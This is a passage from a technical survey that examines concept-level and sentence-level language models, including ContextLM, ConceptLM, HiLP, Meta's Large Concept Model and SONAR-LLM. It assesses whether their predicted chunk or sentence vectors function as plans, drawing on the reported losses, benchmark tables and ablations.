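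A contrastive loss also failed, even though it only requires the prediction to be closer to the right block than to wrong ones, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that the embedder was still learning, so the target vectors kept changing during training. Ho and colleagues suggest using vectors from a separate, already trained text-embedding model as targets. They also warn that errors would build up over several predicted blocks. Block vectors have no list of allowed values like a token vocabulary, so a program can't round a predicted vector to a valid one.

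The failure is little evidence of how much ordinary context embeddings encode about the next block. A context embedding can contain much information about that block without resembling its input vector, and forcing the resemblance may use capacity the token decoder needs for other information. Two later designs, ContextLM and ConceptLM, again use chunk-level losses.

### Work since 2024

As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the nearest-token analysis on a Block Transformer or extended it with probes. Later work on the architecture has mostly concerned speed and prediction quality. Ichikawa and colleagues describe its hierarchy as largely a way of structuring attention for efficiency, but their own model adds a loss that trains the decoder's states to match the encoder's, measured by cosine similarity. At equal sizes, its perplexity was sometimes slightly better than the Block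 Transformer's and sometimes worse, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of that loss.

Zhang's TurboMamba would be a useful model for a follow-up. Its local model receives one prefix from the global state, then the actual vector of the previous block's last token, in the position where the Block Transformer has its second prefix. Since the global state no longer has to supply the last token, reading its prefix might show more clearly what else the state contains. Zhang did not examine this prefix, and a follow-up would probably need a larger model than the published one.

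## Predicting the next chunk in ContextLM and ConceptLM

Ho and colleagues found that training a global state to match the next block made their model worse. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has had more success with a similar idea. Its models, ContextLM and ConceptLM, keep an ordinary token-level transformer and add a small global model that predicts a vector for the next four tokens. The group aimed mainly for better prediction and secondarily for speed. It also says that ConceptLM "implicitly implements planning before generation", which Ho and colleagues did not claim for the Block Transformer.

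### ContextLM

*Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a transformer into an encoder and a decoder and places a two-layer "context predictor" between them. The model averages the encoder's states over each chunk of four tokens. The predictor uses the averages so far to compute a vector $\hat c$ for the next chunk, and the model adds $\hat c$ to the token states that the decoder uses to generate that chunk.

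After "The old dog slept", for example, the model adds the same $\hat c$ to the states at "slept", "while", "the" and "rain". From those four positions, the decoder predicts "while", "the", "rain" and "fell". The decoder also attends to every earlier token, so it can bypass $\hat c$ and still use all the preceding context.

The only loss is the usual one on tokens, although the paper describes a next-context prediction objective. Like the global states of MegaByte and the Block Transformer, $\hat c$ has no target of its own. Its training signal is the summed error on the four tokens it helps to predict.

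With GPT-2 as the base model and 1.5 billion parameters, ContextLM reached a perplexity of 14.60 on web text, compared with 15.25 for the plain model and 15.14 for a parameter-matched version with two extra token layers. The gains were smaller in larger models trained for longer. In the Pythia family, trained on 300 billion tokens, ContextLM lowered perplexity from 18.27 to 14.96 at 70 million parameters but only from 7.26 to 7.16 at 1.4 billion.

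Dai and colleagues also trained a flat GPT-2 to predict each of the next four tokens with separate outputs. Its perplexity was 16.72, worse than the plain model's, and they conclude that predicting a higher-level vector gives a more informative training signal. The comparison is weak because this kind of multi-token prediction generally doesn't help models under about three billion parameters.

The paper examines the model's internals in only one example, a text about a new phone with a graphene battery. ContextLM attended more than GPT-2 did to "battery" and to the "This" that refers back to it. The example concerns how the decoder uses earlier words, so it doesn't show what $\hat c$ contains.

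### How ConceptLM predicts a chunk

ConceptLM gives the predicted vector a target. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds that target with vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the closest entry in a learned list called a codebook. If the entries are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 4), the vector (3, 1) becomes (4, 0). To avoid an enormous codebook, ConceptLM cuts each vector into segments and gives each segment its own codebook of 64 entries.

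A 160-million-parameter model has token states of 768 numbers and uses 12 codebooks. It works as follows:

1. The model averages the states of the four tokens in a chunk to get a vector $c$.
2. It cuts $c$ into 12 segments of 64 numbers and finds the closest codebook entry for each. Joined together, these entries form the quantized vector $d$.
3. Two transformer layers run over the averages of the chunks so far. For each segment of the next chunk, they assign a weight to each of the 64 entries.
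4. The model adds up the entries according to their weights and joins the 12 sums into the prediction $\hat c$.
5. It adds $\hat c$ to the token states, as in ContextLM.

For segment $s$, with entries $e^s_n$ and weights $w^s_n$, the fourth step is

$$\hat c^{\,s}=\sum_{n=1}^{64} w^s_n\,e^s_n.$$

The training loss is the unweighted sum of three parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NTP}}=-\sum_t\log p\big(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},\hat c\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{NCP}}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m\lVert\hat c_m-c_m\rVert^2,$$

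$$\mathcal L_{\text{VQ}}=\lVert \text{sg}(c)-d\rVert^2+\beta\lVert c-\text{sg}(d)\rVert^2.$$

The first is the ordinary next-token loss. The second, for next-concept prediction, compares the predicted vector with the real average for each of the text's $M$ chunks. The third, in which sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, trains the codebooks. Its first term moves the chosen entries towards the averages. Its second term, as written, would also move the averages towards the entries, although Liu and colleagues say that this loss does not change the token states.

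The quantized vector $d$ appears only in the third loss. The transformer layers take the unquantized averages as input, and the second loss also compares $\hat c$ with an unquantized average, so the model never has to identify the correct code. The codebooks only limit which vectors it can predict.

This makes the weights harder to interpret than they look. Suppose the model is certain of the next four tokens, but a segment of their average lies halfway between two entries. The best weights are then 50:50, just as they might be if the model were undecided between two different chunks.

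### Results against parameter-matched models

The table gives perplexity on web text, then average accuracy on nine benchmarks, for GPT-2 models.

| Parameters | Plain GPT-2 | Two extra token layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 22.04 / 38.0 | 21.22 / 38.4 | 20.68 / 39.1 | 20.56 / 38.9 |
| 355 million | 17.97 / 40.6 | 17.67 / 41.4 | 17.03 / 41.9 | 16.81 / 42.3 |
| 774 million | 16.01 / 42.8 | 15.89 / 42.8 | 15.41 / 43.9 | 15.20 / 44.0 |
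| 1.5 billion | 14.99 / 43.9 | 14.94 / 43.5 | 14.60 / 45.0 | 14.40 / 45.1 |

ConceptLM predicts better than the parameter-matched model at every size. ContextLM, which has no target for its predicted vector, already achieves most of that lead. ContextLM's lead is smaller here than in the earlier paper because Liu and colleagues retrained the two baselines and got better scores from them.

They also added the two concept layers to Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. The result averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 47.2 for a version with two extra token layers and 47.5 for Llama with the same further training and no new layers. The 0.1-point lead over Llama without new layers is too small to be evidence that chunk prediction helped, though the researchers point out that new layers are hard to fit into an already trained model.

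### What the ablation supports

Liu and colleagues tested which losses matter by training a 160-million-parameter Pythia version on 30 billion tokens with different combinations of losses, keeping the architecture the same.

| Losses | Average accuracy | Average perplexity | Perplexity on general text | Perplexity on LAMBADA (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token only | 39.6 | 69.3 | 12.64 | 192.9 |
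| Token and quantization | 39.8 | 75.6 | 12.62 | 218.7 |
| Token and chunk prediction | 39.5 | 76.3 | 13.21 | 214.7 |
| All three | 40.3 | 68.1 | 12.64 | 190.1 |

On these averages, chunk prediction helps only when combined with the quantization loss. But the average perplexity covers four tests, and one version of LAMBADA dominates it because its values are much higher. That test accounts for the whole rise from 69.3 to 75.6 when quantization is added. The evidence that chunk prediction hurts without quantization is stronger, because perplexity rose on all four tests.

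The gain from using all three losses is less certain. Perplexity on general text is 12.64 both with all three and with the token loss alone. Accuracy rises by 0.7 points with all three, but it also varied between 39.5 and 40.7 with the number of codebooks, and the table has no error bars. The same experiment with two extra token layers gave a perplexity of 12.77 and an accuracy of 40.1. The token loss alone is enough to produce the advantage in general-text perplexity, so that advantage comes from the added layers and how the model uses them. Training the model to predict the next chunk may have improved the benchmark scores a little.

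Adding concept layers helped more than adding token layers. With six extra concept layers, ConceptLM reached a perplexity of 12.45 and an accuracy of 40.9, compared with 12.74 and 40.1 with six extra token layers. This is a good reason to run some layers on chunks, but it doesn't show that those layers plan.

### A plan or a preview of four tokens

The prediction target depends on where the concept layers are placed. In the GPT-2 models in the table, they come before the first ordinary layer, so $c$ is an average of four plain token vectors. An average does not depend on order, so "The dog bit Sam" and "Sam bit the dog" have the same target, apart from differences caused by capitalization.

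One can work out what an ideal prediction of such a target would be. A squared-error loss is smallest at the expected value, which here is

$$\hat c^{\,*}=\frac14\sum_v n_v\,e(v),$$

where $e(v)$ is the vector of token $v$, and $n_v$ is the number of times $v$ should appear among the next four tokens, on average, given the text so far. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, but this is known in advance.) The ideal prediction is thus a list of expected word counts.

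Such a list can be useful, but it doesn't show which words go together. If a two-token chunk is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", each of the four tokens has an expected count of one half. The counts would be the same if the options were "New Angeles" and "Los York".

The actual $\hat c$ may differ from this ideal because the token loss also shapes it. In the Pythia and Llama models, the concept layers come after the first ordinary layer, so the target can include some word order and context, but it is still much closer to a blurred preview of four tokens than to an abstract idea. Liu and colleagues tried averaging states from deeper in the network, which tend to be more abstract. They report the best generalisation at three-quarters of the depth, but the lowest perplexity on general text with the concept layers at the very start.

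The codebooks do not force the target to be abstract either. Twelve codebooks of 64 entries allow $64^{12}$ combinations, or about $5\times10^{21}$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $6\times10^{18}$ four-token strings, as noted in the paper's appendix. In principle, each string could therefore be assigned a different set of hundreds of combinations.

The appendices show how often the model used each entry in a test with 12 codebooks of 1,024 entries. It used almost all of them, which rules out a common failure in which the model relies on only a few entries. The appendices don't interpret the codes or show whether an entry stands for a topic, a grammatical pattern or a frequent word. Printing the chunks that share an entry would be an easy first check.

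ConceptLM has forward content if $\hat c$ predicts the next four tokens better than a few recent tokens would. This seems likely because the model trains for it directly, but the paper does not make the comparison. ConceptLM lacks commitment because it does not sample the weighted sum. The second loss also does not directly train $\hat c$ to cover anything beyond the next chunk. Lengthening the chunks from 4 to 16 tokens raised perplexity on general text slightly, from 12.64 to 12.73, and lowered accuracy from 40.3 to 39.8.

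The experiments therefore don't justify the term "planning". Liu and colleagues built a model that explicitly predicts the next few words, and the decoder can combine this prediction with the information it already has. In the GPT-2 version, the prediction would be easier to interpret than the Block Transformer's prefixes because its target is an average of token vectors. Listing the tokens nearest to the prediction would directly show which words the model predicts.

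### A larger successor

In September 2026 the same group, writing as the Intern-NCP Team, described a model with 8.9 billion parameters in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*. It has 32 token layers, with eight concept layers inserted in the middle. The target is now an average of states that have passed through 16 layers, so it can contain far more context than the word counts above. The model forms its prediction as before, and the report says explicitly that it takes an expectation over the codes instead of sampling one.

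The researchers trained it on 5.73 trillion tokens. It has more parameters than OLMo-3-7B, the flat model on which they based it. It averaged 49.0 on their benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 46.6 for OLMo-3-7B, and 57.6 after the second, compared with 57.0. In a shorter comparison over 200 billion tokens, adding the chunk-prediction loss lowered the token loss further, but the full model only approached a flat model of equal size, while using 85 per cent of the computation.

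In one of two further experiments on what the predicted vectors do, the team froze the token layers and retrained only the codebooks and the heads that assign the weights, about 17 million parameters. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 40.3 to 49.5, and the average on two mathematics tests rose from 30.6 to 34.8. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, the retraining must have affected the decoder through $\hat c$, so the decoder evidently responds to that vector. However, it may be responding to a general signal about the kind of answer wanted, and the experiment did not change one predicted word to see whether the text changed accordingly.

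The other experiment used a small drafting network that proposes 16 tokens at once for the main model to check. The drafter already received five of the main model's hidden states. Adding the concept vector of the last complete chunk raised the average number of tokens gained per check from 5.93 to 6.18, a 4.2 per cent increase. The vector therefore either helps predict several tokens ahead or makes existing information easier to use, though the gain is small. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* also uses the same symbol for this vector as for the average of tokens already written, so the vector may summarise the last chunk rather than forecast the next.

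### Hierarchical Latent Prediction

A model might plan more if its training targets lay further ahead. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea, called HiLP, in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*. HiLP builds on NextLat, an earlier method that trains a flat model's hidden states to be predictable one step at a time. In NextLat, a small network predicts $h_{t+1}$ from the state $h_t$ and the next token. It can repeat this to predict states several steps ahead, but errors accumulate.

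HiLP adds a second level. An attention layer combines the last $k$ hidden states into a summary $u_t$, and another network predicts the summary $k$ positions later in one jump, without being given the tokens in between:

$$\mathcal L_u=\text{SmoothL1}\big(\text{sg}(u_{t+k}),\,\hat u_{t+k}\big),\qquad \hat u_{t+k}=p_\phi(u_t).$$

SmoothL1 is a variant of squared error that penalises large errors less. An extra output learns to predict the next token from $h_t$ and $u_t$ together. After training, the developers remove the whole upper level and generate text with the flat model.

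The researchers trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval programming problems solved and the average number of tokens accepted per step when the model drafts ahead.

| Training method | HumanEval | Accepted tokens, code | Accepted tokens, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 8.77 | – | – |
| Multi-token prediction | 9.21 | 2.57 | 2.11 |
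| NextLat | 10.58 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| HiLP | 11.33 | 3.41 | 2.59 |

Most of the improvement comes from NextLat, and the second level adds a little on code and almost nothing on web text. HiLP's advantage is clearest for tokens further ahead. On code, its eighth drafted token matched the main model's choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for NextLat, but its second and third tokens matched slightly less often than NextLat's. HiLP's match rate rose from 29 per cent at the seventh token to 34 per cent at the eighth, which suggests a noisy measurement. Shi and colleagues also report that HiLP's prediction error grew more slowly over eight steps.

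These results are modest evidence that a longer-range loss makes hidden states more useful for predicting text several tokens away. The target $u_{t+k}$ is less distant than its index suggests, because it summarises the next window, positions $t+1$ to $t+k$. It resembles ConceptLM's next chunk in this respect, but it is built from the network's hidden states instead of nearly raw token vectors. The prediction is again deterministic, so it doesn't commit the model to a particular continuation.

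HiLP also offers less to interpret than ConceptLM, because the component that predicts the next window is removed before the model generates text. Shi and colleagues did not probe the summaries or translate them into words. One could keep the upper predictor running alongside the flat model and train a probe to decode the upcoming words from $\hat u_{t+k}$. The generated text would not depend on $\hat u_{t+k}$, so the probe could at best show what the model is likely to write.

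## Predicting the next sentence in the Large Concept Model and SONAR-LLM

While ConceptLM predicts a vector for four tokens, Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM) predicts one for a whole sentence. A separate decoder then writes the sentence from that vector alone. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) call each sentence a "concept". They argue that flat models lack "explicit reasoning and planning at multiple levels of abstraction", and compare their model to a speaker who prepares the ideas of a talk but not the exact words.

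### From sentences to vectors and back

The LCM uses SONAR, an existing sentence encoder and decoder. The encoder turns a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder turns that vector back into text. SONAR learned to do this mainly by translating between English and 200 other languages, with all the information about a sentence passing through its single vector. A sentence and its translation therefore get similar vectors.

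The developers kept SONAR frozen and trained only the global model between its two halves. With $E$ for the encoder, $G$ for the global model and $D$ for the decoder, the system computes

$$v_j=E(\text{sentence }j),\qquad \hat v_{j+1}=G(v_1,\dots,v_j),\qquad \text{sentence }j+1=D(\hat v_{j+1}).$$

The global state is $\hat v_{j+1}$, and the training loss compares it directly with the real next vector. Information from earlier sentences has no other path to the output, so a name from three sentences ago can reappear only if the vector encodes it. Sentences in the training data averaged 27 tokens, nearly seven times the length of a ConceptLM chunk.

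The global model can use its own predicted vectors as input for the next step, so in principle it could produce the vectors for a whole answer before the decoder generates the first word.

### Regression and the averaged sentence

The simplest version, Base-LCM, minimises the squared error $\lVert\hat v_{j+1}-v_{j+1}\rVert^2$. Suppose that after the sentence about the old dog, a story is equally likely to continue with "At noon the rain stopped" or "Then someone knocked at the door". The prediction with the lowest expected error is the midpoint of the two sentences' vectors.

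Barrault and colleagues compared this version with two that use diffusion and two that use codes, all with about 1.6 billion parameters. The first four columns come from predicting the next sentence of web text. The last column comes from writing stories after further training, and includes a flat model of 1.4 billion parameters for comparison.

| Model | Distance from true vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | True sentence closer than others (%) | Gain from context | Story coherence |
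|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1 | −0.105 | 0.482 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1 | 1.110 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4 | 1.134 | 0.938 |
| Codes, continuous target | 0.279 | 0.283 | 77.2 | 0.715 | 0.847 |
| Codes, discrete target | 0.270 | 0.282 | 75.0 | 0.359 | 0.704 |
| Flat model | – | – | – | – | 0.984 |

The third column gives the share of other sentences that were farther from the prediction than the true next sentence was. The gain from context is how much the ten preceding sentences raised GPT-2's log-probability per token for the generated sentence. A separate classifier, trained to tell natural documents from ones with shuffled sentences, scored coherence from 0 to 1.

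Base-LCM, the regression model, came closest to the true vector, as expected from its loss. But this advantage disappeared once the decoder turned the prediction into a sentence and SONAR encoded that sentence again. The sentences were also only weakly related to the preceding text, so GPT-2 assigned them a slightly lower probability. Barrault and colleagues suggest that Base-LCM averages the plausible continuations.

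The distances fit this explanation. Let the possible next vectors have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. An ideal average has an expected squared error of $s^2$, while a vector $v'$ drawn at random from the same possibilities has twice that:

$$\mathbb E\lVert v-\mu\rVert^2=s^2,\qquad \mathbb E\lVert v-v'\rVert^2=2s^2.$$

A perfect sampler should therefore be about $\sqrt2$ (1.41) times as far from the true vector as a perfect average. Across the experiment's four text collections, the one-network diffusion model was 1.33 to 1.41 times as far away as Base-LCM. Neither model is perfect, so the match may be partly luck, but the diffusion models' larger distances are not evidence that they predict worse.

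### How diffusion settles on one sentence

Diffusion is the method behind many image generators. During training, the developers mix the next sentence's vector $v$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$v^{(t)}=\alpha_t v+\sigma_t\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1.$$

The network receives the noisy vector and the earlier sentences, and learns to recover $v$. To generate a sentence, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, usually over 40 steps. In the one-network version, a single transformer processes the earlier sentences and removes the noise. The two-network version has a small transformer that processes the earlier sentences once and a larger one that removes the noise.

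The loss is again a squared error, but it no longer produces an average at the end. Place the two possible sentences at $-1$ and $+1$ on a line. Given a noisy value $z$, the best guess at the original is

$$\mathbb E[v\mid z]=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t z}{\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

At the start $\alpha_t$ is zero, so the guess is 0, the same midpoint that regression gives. A value of 0.3 leads to a guess of 0.40 when noise makes up half of the variance, and 0.99 when it makes up a tenth. A small random lean towards one sentence grows as the noise shrinks, and with different noise the process may end at the other sentence.

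The diffusion LCM can commit to one possible next sentence before decoding it into words, because it starts from random noise that affects which sentence it produces. Barrault and colleagues do not report how much the sentences vary when the preceding text is the same and the noise differs, so it is unclear whether the noise usually changes what happens next or only the wording.

The chosen sentence also tends to repeat earlier material. On web text, the two-network model's vector was on average 2.3 times as similar to its closest earlier sentence as the true next sentence was. Part of the cause is guidance, a technique that exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the earlier text. Stronger guidance increased both the gain from context and paraphrasing. A high gain from context may therefore partly reflect the restating of earlier sentences, which is only weakly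 a forecast of the next one.

The range of noise levels used in training also affects the result. With a wider range, the true sentence was closer to the prediction than 80.3 per cent of the other sentences were, up from 75.4 per cent, although the predictions were farther from the true sentence on average. With a narrow range, the figure fell to 70.6 per cent and the predictions moved closer to the true sentence, much as in regression.

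### Choosing a sentence code by code

The third approach replaces each vector with a series of codes. The first codebook, with 8,192 entries, gives a rough approximation. The second approximates the remaining error, and so on through 64 codebooks. A sentence then takes up 832 bits.

The model predicts these codes in order before the decoder writes any words. At each step it takes one entry, where ConceptLM takes a weighted sum, so it doesn't have to blend incompatible sentences. The version with discrete targets assigns a probability to each entry. The version with continuous targets predicts the target vector by regression, then takes an entry close to the part still missing.

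Both can sample, but in the next-sentence tests they always used the top-ranked entry, so the preceding context determined each prediction, as in greedy decoding. For the stories, the models sampled from the top three or five entries.

Codes worked better than regression but worse than diffusion, perhaps partly because they lose detail. When the developers reduced a sentence's SONAR vector to 64 codes, the decoder's text matched the original only about 70 per cent as well as it did with the full vector. Barrault and colleagues think that codes might do better in a sentence space designed for them.

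### A readable vector before the first word

Of the designs so far, the diffusion LCM produces the sentence vector that is the strongest candidate for a plan. The vector exists before any word of the sentence is generated, it can reflect a random choice, and the decoder depends on it completely. It can also be read without a probe, because SONAR's decoder turns it into text.

The vector is not tied to English wording either. A seven-billion-parameter LCM trained only on English could summarise news in other languages, including Burmese and Hausa, by encoding the source text and decoding the predicted vectors into the same language. On average, it scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B across the six languages both models officially support.

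But the vectors reveal only the next sentence. Someone reading them would see about 27 tokens ahead, without learning why the system produced that sentence or what the paragraph will say after it. The global model's inner layers may contain information about later sentences, but the researchers did not probe them.

The experiments also leave it uncertain how much the prediction captures about the next sentence. The true sentence was closer to the prediction than about three-quarters of the others were, compared with half by chance, but a vector that captured only the topic might do nearly as well. A simple baseline would use the last sentence's vector as the prediction for the next one.

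Choosing whole sentences in advance did not make the LCM's text better than that of flat models. The small flat model in the table had the highest coherence score. On news summarisation, the seven-billion-parameter LCM scored 36.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, compared with 35.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, a classifier rated the LCM's sentences as less fluent (0.77 compared with 0.97). The classifier may favour the style of language models, since it scored human-written summaries at only 0.85.

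The LCM was behind on both measures when expanding a short summary into a full article, a task that should reward planning more. Its ROUGE-L was 30.9 compared with 37.8, and its fluency was 0.47 compared with 0.84. *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, an outside commentary, criticizes the developers for omitting standard tests such as MMLU.

### Fragile sentence vectors

A predicted vector is useful only if the decoder can turn it into the right sentence. Because a small error can sometimes change the text completely, Barrault and colleagues measured how well sentences survive noise. They took 50 million pieces of text, rescaled each vector and mixed it with random noise,

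$$v_r=\sqrt{1-r}\,v+\sqrt r\,\epsilon,$$

at nine levels from $r=0.1$ to $r=0.9$. They then decoded the result and compared it with the original in two ways. BLEU measures overlap in words and phrases, while a second sentence encoder measures similarity in meaning. A sentence is fragile if its average similarity to the original is low.

The wording changed faster than the meaning as the noise increased. Longer sentences were more fragile, and the researchers warn that those over 250 characters could be very difficult for SONAR and the LCM. They capped sentences at 200 characters in the training data. The most fragile 5 per cent were mainly links, references, identification codes, numbers and text in mixed languages. A plan that depended on an exact figure would therefore be at risk, whereas the Block Transformer could retrieve a seven-digit number through its context embedding.

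The quality of the decoded text also depends partly on how the decoder was trained. The team trained a new decoder on vectors with added noise, and it handled errors much better. It also reproduced clean web text more accurately, raising the BLEU score from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100. Even from an exact vector, though, a decoder does not always recover the exact words.

Random noise only roughly approximates the LCM's errors. For example, if the LCM predicts the average of two sentence vectors, its error has a particular direction. SONAR's training also keeps sentences with very similar meanings close together but doesn't ensure this for loosely related sentences, and a model that predicts the next sentence has to work with both. A more direct test would measure the distance between each predicted vector and the vector of the sentence decoded from it, but the published figures give only the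 distance from each of these two vectors to the vector of the true next sentence.

### A plan for each paragraph

Barrault and colleagues also tried to make the LCM plan beyond the next sentence. They envisage a separate planning model that takes over whenever the LCM predicts a paragraph break. It would produce a plan for the next stretch of text, which the LCM would then write with the plan as part of its input.

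In the experiment, one model did both jobs, and each plan was a single sentence vector. To make training data, the researchers split documents into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and had Llama 3.1 8B describe each paragraph's topic in at most one short sentence. Their instructions gave "An old enemy of Superman's, Voltar, appeared and challenged him" as an example of a good description and "Superman" as a bad one. The data contained about 320 million paragraphs and 1.5 billion sentence vectors.

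The resulting model, the Large Planning Concept Model, learned to predict break vectors and plan vectors along with ordinary sentences. The baseline was a one-network diffusion LCM of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without breaks or plans. Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of the generated stories from 0 to 5, with the break and plan vectors left out. The researchers had found that its ratings agreed moderately with human judgements (0.48, where 1 is perfect), and more closely than those of the classifier they had used for the earlier stories.

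The planning model averaged 2.82 and the baseline 2.74. The difference is statistically significant but only about an eighth of the typical spread between stories. Both averages fall between the judge's descriptions "still difficult to understand" and "moderately coherent".

The gain is hard to attribute to the plans because the planning model also learned where paragraphs end, which might have helped on its own. A version trained with paragraph breaks but no plans would separate the two effects. The same Llama model wrote the training descriptions and judged the results, so the planning model might have learned a style that Llama rates highly. One passage in the paper also describes the topic sentences as belonging to each "preceding" paragraph, so it is less clear that every plan came before the text it was about.

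Even so, a plan vector of this kind comes closer to the full definition of a plan than any other global state in these designs. It is meant to cover up to nine sentences, and a person can read it as a short description. Because the model generates it by diffusion, the vector can set the topic of the next paragraph before the first sentence exists.

The paper reports no experiment that changes the plan, so it is unknown whether the sentences follow it. A researcher could easily test this by replacing the predicted plan with the encoding of a different topic sentence and checking whether the paragraph changes topic. Swapping in a plan from another story would also show whether coherence depends on the right plan. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a test or a larger version of the original experiment.

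### SONAR-LLM

SONAR-LLM, an August 2025 model from the Russian research institute AIRI, keeps the sentence vectors but changes the loss. Its developers say they made the change because the regression LCM was unstable and the diffusion version was no faster than a flat model.

The new model predicts a single vector in one pass, as Base-LCM does. But the developers don't compare this vector with the real one. They give it to SONAR's frozen decoder and measure how well the decoder then predicts each token $x_{j+1,k}$ of the real next sentence:

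$$\mathcal L=-\sum_k\log p_D\big(x_{j+1,k}\,\big|\,\hat v_{j+1},\,x_{j+1,1},\dots,x_{j+1,k-1}\big).$$

The training signal passes back through the decoder and changes only the global model.

The models trained for the SONAR-LLM paper had 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, SONAR-LLM's loss improved with model size at least as well as that of either kind of LCM. GPT-4o rated SONAR-LLM's stories above those of both LCMs for grammar, coherence, creativity and plot consistency. SONAR-LLM matched a flat model on measures of word overlap. After training on a broader mixture of text, it also summarised news better than the earlier sentence-level models.

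SONAR-LLM's developers calculate that it needs less computation than a flat model for texts longer than 4,096 tokens. The quality results cover only small models and English text, and a single language model rated the stories.

#### What the predicted vector now means

The change of loss gives the vector a different meaning. Write $S$ for the next sentence and $U_{\le j}$ for the text so far. The expected loss is then

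$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L]=H(S\mid U_{\le j})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S\mid U_{\le j})\,\big\|\,p_D(S\mid\hat v_{j+1})\big).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next sentence that remains given the previous ones, which the model can't change. The second measures the mismatch between the true probabilities of each next sentence and the decoder's probabilities. The best vector is the one that makes the decoder's probabilities most accurate, wherever it lies in SONAR's space.

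In the example, an ideal vector would lead the decoder to give "At" and "Then" equal probability and then finish whichever sentence it had begun. The model doesn't have to average the sentences about the rain and the knock, which may explain much of the improvement over regression. But it also no longer selects one sentence before decoding. SONAR-LLM's prediction is deterministic, so any random choice between the two sentences happens when the decoder samples a word, as in the Block Transformer.

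Decoding the vector once would therefore show only one of the sentences it allows. The vector need not lie near that of any real sentence. Khashabi and colleagues found with GPT-2 that a frozen network can respond usefully to a vector whose position suggests something else. Sampling many continuations from one vector would better show what it represents, as with the Block Transformer's context embeddings. If the continuations described different events, the vector would represent probabilities for several possible next sentences.

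The frozen decoder probably limits how many possibilities the vector can express, because SONAR trained it to reproduce one particular sentence from each vector. Training the decoder as well lowered the token loss. This is consistent with such a limit, but the decoder could also have adapted to new kinds of text. Summaries did not improve, but the share of correct answers nearly doubled on tests that require finding exact numbers or strings in a long text. The frozen decoder therefore seems to have had trouble with the same kind of content that was fragile in Meta's tests.

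### Sentence vectors in 2026

Meta's researchers have since worked mainly on extending the sentence space to more kinds of input. In February 2026 they mapped images and video into it and found that an LCM trained only on English text could handle some visual tasks without further training. They also trained a diffusion version on both images and text. It matched other vision-language models on captioning and question answering, and outperformed them in 61 languages other than English.

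Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, describe a successor to SONAR that covers about 4,200 language varieties, as well as speech, code and mathematical expressions. Training on code and mathematics may make such content less fragile. They also built Spectrum, a language model that takes sequences of the successor's sentence vectors as input. Spectrum was trained only on English text but scored 61 per cent on a multilingual reading test, a 16 per cent improvement on Llama 3.2 3B. This result shows that the vectors preserve meaning across languages, but it doesn't show whether a model can use them to plan.

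Other groups also predict larger units, but without a fixed sentence space. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* contrasts the LCM with its own approach, which learns the higher-level vectors inside the language model. This removes the dependence on SONAR's decoder, but also the simplest way to read a predicted vector.

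## Sentence prediction in a pretrained model

Meta trained the LCM from scratch on vectors from a frozen sentence encoder. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (May 2025) instead adapted copies of GPT-2, an ordinary flat model, to predict a vector for the next step in a chain of reasoning. They trained their own encoder, so they could compare vectors that have to reproduce a sentence with vectors that have to predict it from the text before. (The paper is also titled *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction*. A different Hwang led the work on H-Net.)

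Most of the experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on four sets of problems:

- GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, with equations as the reasoning steps.
- CommonsenseQA asks everyday questions with five possible answers. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps for training.
- ProsQA tests logic with invented categories, asking for instance whether Sally is a "hilpus" or a "sterpus".
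- Blocksworld asks how many moves it takes to rearrange seven blocks.

Each reasoning step is one unit.

### Semantic and contextual vectors

The encoder processes some text and outputs its hidden state at the last token. The decoder, which shares the encoder's weights, has to write a reasoning step from that vector alone. For a question $q$ with steps $s_1, s_2,\dots$, the two kinds of vector are

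$$v_i^{\text{sem}}=E(s_i),\qquad v_i^{\text{ctx}}=E(q,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

Both have the same loss, the decoder's error on the tokens $s_{i,k}$ of step $i$:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_k\log p_D\big(s_{i,k}\,\big|\,v_i,\,s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,k-1}\big).$$

The semantic and contextual vectors differ only in the encoder's input. In one GSM8K problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner uses three and then four, and sells the rest for two dollars each, so the steps are 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The encoder computes the semantic vector for the second step from the equation 9 × 2 = 18 itself, and the contextual vector from the question and the first equation, so the contextual vector has to predict the second equation.

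A third kind, called contextual-contrastive, adds a contrastive loss whose target is the semantic vector of the same step.

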